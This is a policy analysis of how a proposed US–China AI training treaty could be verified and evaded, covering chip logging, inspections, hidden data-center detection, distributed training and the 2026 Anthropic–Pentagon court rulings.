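An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body that keeps the chip register, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency the head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

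A government that suspects a secret project could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters' model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that convention's council vote to stop it. The Council would also need consensus to find that a government had broken the AI treaty. The United States and China, which have the most chips, would therefore have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies to check on each other.

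A violator could also finish a training run before the complaint process ends. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in seven hours, and one 17 times that size in five days. Inspectors at the site could have the power cut, unless the host government had already expelled them. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

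The draft is unusually explicit about the use of force. If diplomacy and sanctions fail, a member with credible evidence may sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data center. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

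In both cases, nuclear-armed states attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so they are poor evidence that the United States would bomb a data center in Inner Mongolia, or that China would bomb one in Tennessee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more believable response: the other side could stop complying too. Each country would have to weigh what it could gain by cheating against the harm of restarting the race. This would deter cheating only if the other side found out in time.

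### How to check a site without reading its secrets

Baker and colleagues divide the inspection of a declared site into three questions. Did the operator do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the chips do anything else?

To answer these questions, inspectors need to examine code, training data and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and can guard together. The developer's files go in, but only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. Each pass-or-fail result carries only one bit of information, so a dishonest inspector could hardly use them to smuggle out a model with 400 billion parameters, which takes up 6.4 trillion bits when stored as 16-bit numbers.

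The MIRI draft offers weaker protection for companies' code, data and models. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the technical body may examine all the code and data, and it can later request copies of the model. The draft forbids unauthorized copying and bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices. But it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. A company in France or South Korea could reasonably fear that its model would end up with its competitors' governments. A trusted cluster would solve much of this problem, and the draft does not prevent the technical body from using one.

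### Shavit's scheme, step by step

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed the best-known method for checking training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind built in 2022.) The method compares a record the chips make automatically with one the developer keeps.

Built-in software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of it. The chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the fragment. Anyone with the same fragment can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the weights from it. The chip stores the hash securely or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.

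Meanwhile, the developer keeps a record of the whole run. The record contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals.

Inspectors later choose chips at random and read their logs. The developer must match each hash to a declared run by producing weights that give the same hash. To check that the run's record is genuine, the inspectors load a saved copy of the weights onto a neutral cluster, repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two will differ slightly because chips do not always round numbers in the same way, so the inspectors must allow a small margin.

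The reruns use far less computation than the training. Repeating 1% of a 10^24 FLOP run takes 10^22 FLOP, or about seven hours on 1,000 H100s. If the reruns match the record, the inspectors know how much computation the run used and which data went into it.

The scheme also makes it harder to split a forbidden run into small ones. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP, each small enough to go unmonitored under the draft treaty. But each run would have to start from the weights produced by the previous one, so the snapshots would show that the runs belonged together.

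### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose the operator has misused a fraction *p* of its chips, and inspectors check *n* of them at random. The chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the operator has misused 1% of the chips, 300 checks are enough for 95% confidence:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

At a site with 10,000 H100s, 1% is 100 chips, which could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 290 days, so 300 checks there would probably expose a violation of the draft treaty. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same 100 chips are 0.1%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks. If they sampled from the world's stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, they would need about 600,000.

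Under Aguirre's cap, a violator would have to misuse about 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the world's stock. About 600 checks would probably be enough to find at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that every check on a misused chip succeeds. If an operator could defeat half the checks, inspectors would need twice as many. The calculation also assumes that the chips are on the inspectors' list and that their owner cannot interfere with the logs.

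That last assumption is the most doubtful. An owner who controls the chip's software could stop the chip from taking snapshots, or scramble the weights before each one. A developer might also forge a training record that passes the reruns. Ansari notes that current methods rest on rules of thumb rather than proofs of security, and that nobody has a system that works for the largest training runs without slowing them too much.

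### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues looked for methods that would not all fail for the same reason. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and described six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

The first is security features inside the AI chips, such as those Shavit's scheme would use. Two more use separate equipment: network taps, which copy the data that chips send one another, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

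Several mediocre layers of verification can together catch most violations. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%. In practice, some failures would be related, because a government that hides a project will probably also try to silence its engineers and tamper with its meters. It will also choose the easiest way to cheat, so if inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a sensible government would cheat at a hidden site.

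The MIRI draft also covers smaller training runs than those Baker and colleagues designed their layers for, which keep thousands of chips busy for months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training and 400 times the level at which it requires approval. Some of the layers might work for smaller runs, but Baker and colleagues warn that checking those runs would require more precise and more intrusive methods.

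Network taps could help inspectors check a training run by recording the traffic between its chips. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so this traffic reveals a lot about what they are doing. Inspectors could rerun the declared work on a trusted cluster and compare its traffic with what the taps recorded. Both governments could examine the taps before installation, and neither would have to trust the chipmaker. But nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared. The strongest versions would also need new hardware next to the chips, because some of the most useful data travel over short links inside a server.

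Inspectors could also limit the network instead of watching it. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs far faster connections than inference (running a finished model), so a site with slow cables could serve users but could not easily train models. This safeguard is weaker than it used to be. Ansari describes training methods in which chips exchange data only once every 38 minutes, and startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also weakens the safeguard, because much of the work consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like inference.

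Analog sensors, such as the power meters already in data centers, can show roughly how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would check whether all the declared work accounts for the total activity measured. But a small measurement error at a big site can hide a large run. In 60 days, 10,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the meters are accurate to within 5%, the operator could hide 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a single run.

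Ansari reports that software trained on power, network and chip data has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Users of the tested systems had no reason to deceive the software. No published study measures how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

**Features inside the chip.** Many AI chips have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have also built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties combine secret data for an agreed calculation without revealing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests privately. The pilot is encouraging, but the partners were cooperating, so it does not show that the chips could withstand a government that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could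 break the current versions.

| Method | Already exists | Tested on a small scale | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Secure boot, Confidential Computing | Private safety tests in the UK | Logs that can verify a whole training run |
| Network taps | Ordinary tools for copying network traffic | No published test for a treaty | Taps and analysis that both governments trust |
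| Analog sensors | Power meters at data centers | Software that recognizes training | Accounting that an owner cannot fool |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Long use in arms control | Not needed | Programs specific to an AI treaty |
| Offline licensing | Paid features that a chip unlocks with a license | No working AI chip | Chips that slow down or stop without a license |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | Open designs for security processors | No working AI chip | A sealed processor that checks all of a chip's work |

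### Licenses and guarantees built into chips

Offline licensing would make chips enforce a limit themselves. An authority signs a license that lets one chip perform a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built into its circuits, then counts its operations as it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new license. Each license is tied to a random number that the chip generated, so the owner cannot use it twice. In one version, from the research institute RAND, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal speed.

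Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features after the customer pays. It shows that the basic idea works, but its customers have little reason to cut a chip open in a laboratory. A more secure design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to shut down some essential part. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need to be larger to resist known attacks.

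Licensing a chip for a set amount of computation does not by itself control what the chip is used for. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month. If 1,000 chips are each licensed for that amount, their owner could use them to serve customers or pool them for a forbidden 10^24 FLOP training run. Licensing is better suited to disabling stolen chips than to enforcing a cap on training.

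Flexible hardware guarantees would address this. Manufacturers would put a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed case, and route all the chip's instructions and data through it. This "guarantee processor" could count the operations in a particular training run and sign a statement of the total. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip. Governments could later update the processor's rules without replacing the hardware.

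Its inventors are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no sign that anyone had manufactured either this design or the scattered blocks and tested them against physical attacks. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and software can alter their readings.

Perfect security may be unnecessary. Ansari thinks governments can afford to attack a few chips in a laboratory but not thousands, and that chips only need to show tampering in a way an inspector would notice. A government could do far more damage by inserting a hidden flaw at the factory, because the flaw would affect every chip.

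Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centers. If work had begun in December 2026, the chips would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to register their chips, so inspectors would have to work on site for years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding devices to existing chips would take only one or two years.

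*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes blunter measures for that period. Inspectors could require proof that a site's declared work accounts for more than 95% of its computation. They could erase the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer had time to save a newly trained model. Or they could recompute the site's outputs to check that almost no hidden data had left it. The post's guess is that any one of these would probably prevent training with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it.

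That guess assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the research. Scher and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2025. They wrote that existing models were too weak to advance AI much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading developers' research. Inspectors would now also have to ask what finished models are working on, which is much more difficult and intrusive.

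### Distrust, spying and the nuclear comparison

Each government would suspect the other of hiding some of its chips. The draft lets both run their own verification and gives them the same information from the technical body. This is sensible, but it does not settle whose equipment they can trust. Nvidia designed most of the world's AI chips, and China has already accused it of putting back doors in its H20 chip. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept an Nvidia chip's report on American training runs, and American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. This is a good reason to develop network taps and sensors that both sides can take apart.

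Inspections could also help spies. Baker and colleagues consider the location of a data center much less sensitive than the model weights inside it, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Military data centers are a harder case, so the draft allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and relies more on automatic checks there. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably use one of these sites, so the sites most likely to contain a secret project could get the weakest inspections until the automatic checks improve.

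Supporters of a treaty often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It monitors more than 700 of them with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its work shows that countries will let foreigners watch valuable and dangerous equipment for decades. A treaty that concentrated AI chips in a few hundred large sites would not need many more inspections than the IAEA already does.

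The comparison is weaker in other ways. Ansari points out that border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas an AI chip looks like other electronics. A stolen model, unlike uranium, can also be copied without limit. The IAEA took decades to build and has no power to switch off a reactor, whereas the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify their use. The Council would have only two members, the United States and China, so a country such as India or Germany might have to let them control its data centers.

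Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and approve training runs. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer. This reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance in exchange for a speculative benefit. Governments would need to watch far fewer people under a treaty with a higher cap.

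### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have started to talk, but about much smaller steps. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

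Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. None of these reports mentions a limit on training or a right to inspect data centers.

An incident channel resembles the first steps in Scher and colleagues' staged plan, which are meant to build confidence and share information. Baker and colleagues think a serious AI accident or attack could make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. They also see a commercial reason to develop verification sooner. If the United States could check how Chinese buyers used American chips, it might be able to sell more of them and ban only the uses it fears. Such a deal would let both countries test taps, sensors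 and trusted clusters on a few data centers without giving up their largest training runs.

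## Finding data centers that nobody has declared

Inspectors can check only the data centers they know about, so a government that wanted to break a treaty like MIRI's would probably train its model at an undeclared site. To find that site, other countries could search satellite images, permits and electricity records, or use sales records to work out whether any chips are missing. Two public projects show how much a search of images and permits can find without help from spies.

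### Epoch AI's catalog

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a public catalog of 13 of the largest AI data centers in the United States. In November 2025 the catalog covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, it covered about 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now lists 96 sites, whose chips and other computing equipment can together draw 15.1 gigawatts.

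A search often starts with a news report or a company announcement. For example, the researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of its generators.

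The researchers also use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips draw. At a Google site in Omaha, an image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. The method fails if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They now expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

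Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity because some chips do more computation per watt. Colossus 2 draws 9% less power than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, but has 36% more capacity.

The 46% can't be read as a detection rate, because Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of their owners were not hiding them. A site may be missing from the catalog only because nobody has looked for it. Epoch AI says that sites under 100 megawatts, which are easier to miss, could add up to a significant amount of computing. A 100-megawatt site draws about ten times as much power as a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Some bigger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation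 of American Scientists, adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes that part of the work harder to repeat.

### Clymer's classifier

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is designed to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on this analysis alone.

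Four small sites are weak evidence for a precise limit. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. Even a classifier that could find half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the total number of sites in the sample or the rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate matters a great deal when searching a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings for every million it examined.

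### Heat and electricity at four sizes

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs of this become weaker as a site gets smaller. The last column below uses the 40% utilization assumed earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Training run possible in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 10^27 FLOP |
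| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10^24 FLOP |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have them, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, so an array of cooling towers beside it looks unusual for a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of chillers as a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

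A data center also uses electricity at a nearly constant rate, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. A utility could search its records for this pattern. A search for 10-megawatt sites would also turn up smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A hidden 0.1-megawatt site would be lost among millions of American businesses with similar demand.

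Searching both overhead images and utilities' power data works better than searching either one alone, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power. But utilities have to cooperate, and a government hiding a project could order its own utilities not to.

### When the owner is hiding the site

The estimates above assume that nobody is trying to deceive the searchers. An owner who generates electricity on site leaves no record with a utility, and one who builds underground leaves much less visible to satellites. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace. Vibration sensors might confirm that an underground site exists, but only if someone already suspects the location and places them nearby. A training run's heavy data traffic mostly stays on the site's internal network,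 so monitoring its internet connection may reveal very little.

For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Amazon's buildings support their caution. Amazon has no need to hide these buildings, yet they hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious outside cooling. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

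The conclusion is based on the limits of the search methods rather than on evidence that such sites exist. Koopmanschap and Barten say researchers have studied deliberate concealment too little to know what is possible, and the range could be too high or too low.

### Counting the missing chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors can start with a fairly complete count. Subtracting the chips they can trace then gives a cap on what anyone could be hiding:

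largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten work this out with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million chips, roughly 25% of the world's total. The unit is apparently H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

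Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says other important owners include neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, and companies involved in national AI projects, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

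A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be almost impossible to hide, but they could also be split into 100 clusters of 10,000. The chip count is therefore most useful for estimating the maximum number of medium-sized sites that could exist, while satellite images are better for ruling out a giant one.

The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large estimates, so a 5% error in the production figure would change it by a million, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten think is missing. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPU chips alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The count would have to be accurate to 0.05% to rule out one hidden cluster of 10,000.

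Smuggling and delivery times add to the error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of China's total, so they presumably appear under other owners. If a known company bought chips and secretly resold them, the calculation would still count them as traced. Vendors may also record a sale when they deliver chips to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips are running in a data center.

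Even a perfect list of owners would not show where the chips are. A government could run a secret project on chips that belong to a well-known company, and the formula would count all of them as traced. The 4.5 million is therefore an upper limit only if the known owners can show inspectors their chips. That is a big condition, but it is realistic because ownership is so concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors with access to those companies' inventories could verify most of the count.

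### Training spread over many small sites

Searching for big buildings is of limited use if a developer can train a big model without one. Chips in a normal training run exchange updates after every step, which requires connections thousands of times faster than home internet. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the other sites a compressed summary of the changes. The sites combine these changes and continue training from the result.

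*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryć, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several clusters from training on chips contributed by a community. The best-known public experiments use community chips. A developer evading a limit would more likely control all the sites, which would make them easier to coordinate.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
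| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips at peak | 112 H100s | At least 160 B200s |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained the larger model over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 participants contributing to each update. The chips computed for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for about 70 seconds. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, although Meta had used nearly twice as much training text. It scored lower than Meta's model on several other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares the Covenant model to models people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. *Orion-100B* describes how the company Macrocosmos has since scaled distributed training to 100 billion parameters.

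Sites can spend most of their time computing and still use that computing less efficiently than a single data center would, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend simply continued to 10,000 sites, training the same model would take six times as much compute as in a single data center.

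At the time of that study, the largest dispersed runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. Dispersed runs are much closer to legal thresholds, and if their compute kept growing at that rate from Covenant-72B's level, one would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a year.

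The INTELLECT-1 training run shows a gap in the MIRI draft. It used up to 14 groups of eight H100s, and each group was half the size at which the draft requires registration. The whole run was six times as large as the draft allows without approval. If the groups were at separate locations and the developer reported nothing, inspectors enforcing the draft would have had no declared site to visit.

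Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated much larger runs. Rahman works at MIRI, which also produced the draft treaty. In the simulation, a developer using only sites below the draft's registration limit could exceed every threshold in present law and in the draft. Exceeding the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP was cheap, while exceeding California's threshold of 10^26 required billions of dollars of hardware. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to as many as 250 times more copies, well beyond what anyone has tested. The finding about low thresholds is fairly convincing, since real runs have come close to that size, but the finding about 10^26 is much more speculative.

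A limit on cluster size therefore can't enforce a limit on training by itself. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips each developer controls in total. BIS's November 2026 rule on renting addresses part of this problem by treating linked data centers as one, but officials would first have to discover that a set of small sites belonged together. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would reveal the connection, because the traffic is encrypted and modest in volume.

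Rahman also recommends that registration rules count memory as well as speed, since a site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Requiring registration of any site with more memory than 16 H100s would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. This would not stop a determined developer, but each additional site would increase the chance that someone notices the project.

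### Informants, purchase records and intelligence agencies

People and paperwork can reveal what satellite images miss. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could lead investigators to a hidden one. The Blackwell rack in Shanghai, which no satellite image could have shown, was discovered because its serial number appeared in a lender's filings.

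Spreading a project across hundreds of small sites creates more of this evidence, because the developer needs more leases, deliveries and technicians than it would for one large site. Rahman argues that each of those workers could become an informant if the law protects and rewards them. Buying chips in small lots might not hide the total, because financial investigators already look for people who split payments to avoid reporting rules. Inspectors who found one site could use its records to find others. They would need to visit the suspected sites at about the same time, since some training methods keep working when a few sites drop out.

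Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests. This is a reasonable reply to their pessimism, but outsiders cannot test it because the agencies do not publish how often they succeed. The search for chips smuggled into China gives some reason for doubt. Journalists, prosecutors and researchers have spent years on it, yet Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number smuggled is still more than five times its lowest, though agencies with secret sources may know more.

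These methods should work much better against companies than against governments. A private developer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips leaves records with banks and sellers that investigators can demand, while a government can keep its purchases secret and punish anyone who talks. Rahman rates informant programs highly effective against private developers but weak against states. Baker and colleagues expect their own search methods to have difficulty detecting well-hidden sites with strong security.

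If an agency found signs of a secret site, inspectors would still have to get inside. One precedent is a nuclear arms control treaty that took effect in 2011, which let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear facilities. But the MIRI draft would let the United States and China each veto an inspection on its own territory, so the other might have to decide how to respond from intelligence alone.

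## Courts: what judges can block, delay or order

A government that acts against an AI company may have to defend the decision in court. The American case that has gone furthest is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which two federal courts considered much the same events in 2026 and reached opposite results.

### Anthropic and the "supply chain risk" label

From March 2025, the Pentagon used versions of Anthropic's Claude model built for national security work. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026),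 Anthropic could enforce the limits only through its contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on March 3. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

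In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

Judge Lin based much of her reasoning on the government's own files. The government's whole case for the label was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, and he counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin did not believe that an official who feared sabotage would have written that.

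The designation before Lin rested on Section 3252, a law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She read the law as aimed at hidden tampering, not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. She also found the decision arbitrary because the government's explanation kept changing. In March it warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Later it relied on the chance that Anthropic would poison a future update, which many other suppliers could also do. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The wrong official assessed the risk, and nobody told Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

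The government did not even defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute allowed it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Section 4713, the law in that case, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it, and that otherwise the government could label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction the government dislikes,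 according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Hostile motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No link between speech and label |
| Chance to respond before the label | Required | Not required |
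| Result | Label canceled | Label upheld |

The different wording of the two laws explains much of this split, but not the disagreement about free speech. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy by Anthropic and broke with it only over the contract. The contract was plausibly the main cause, but Michael's memo expressly listed the company's statements to the press, so it is hard to accept that speech played no part. The government would have had a stronger argument if it had said it would have acted the same way without those statements, which is a recognized defense to a retaliation claim.

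### What the Anthropic rulings mean for other AI companies

Michael said after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The Section 4713 label did remain in force, because the D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend it during the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

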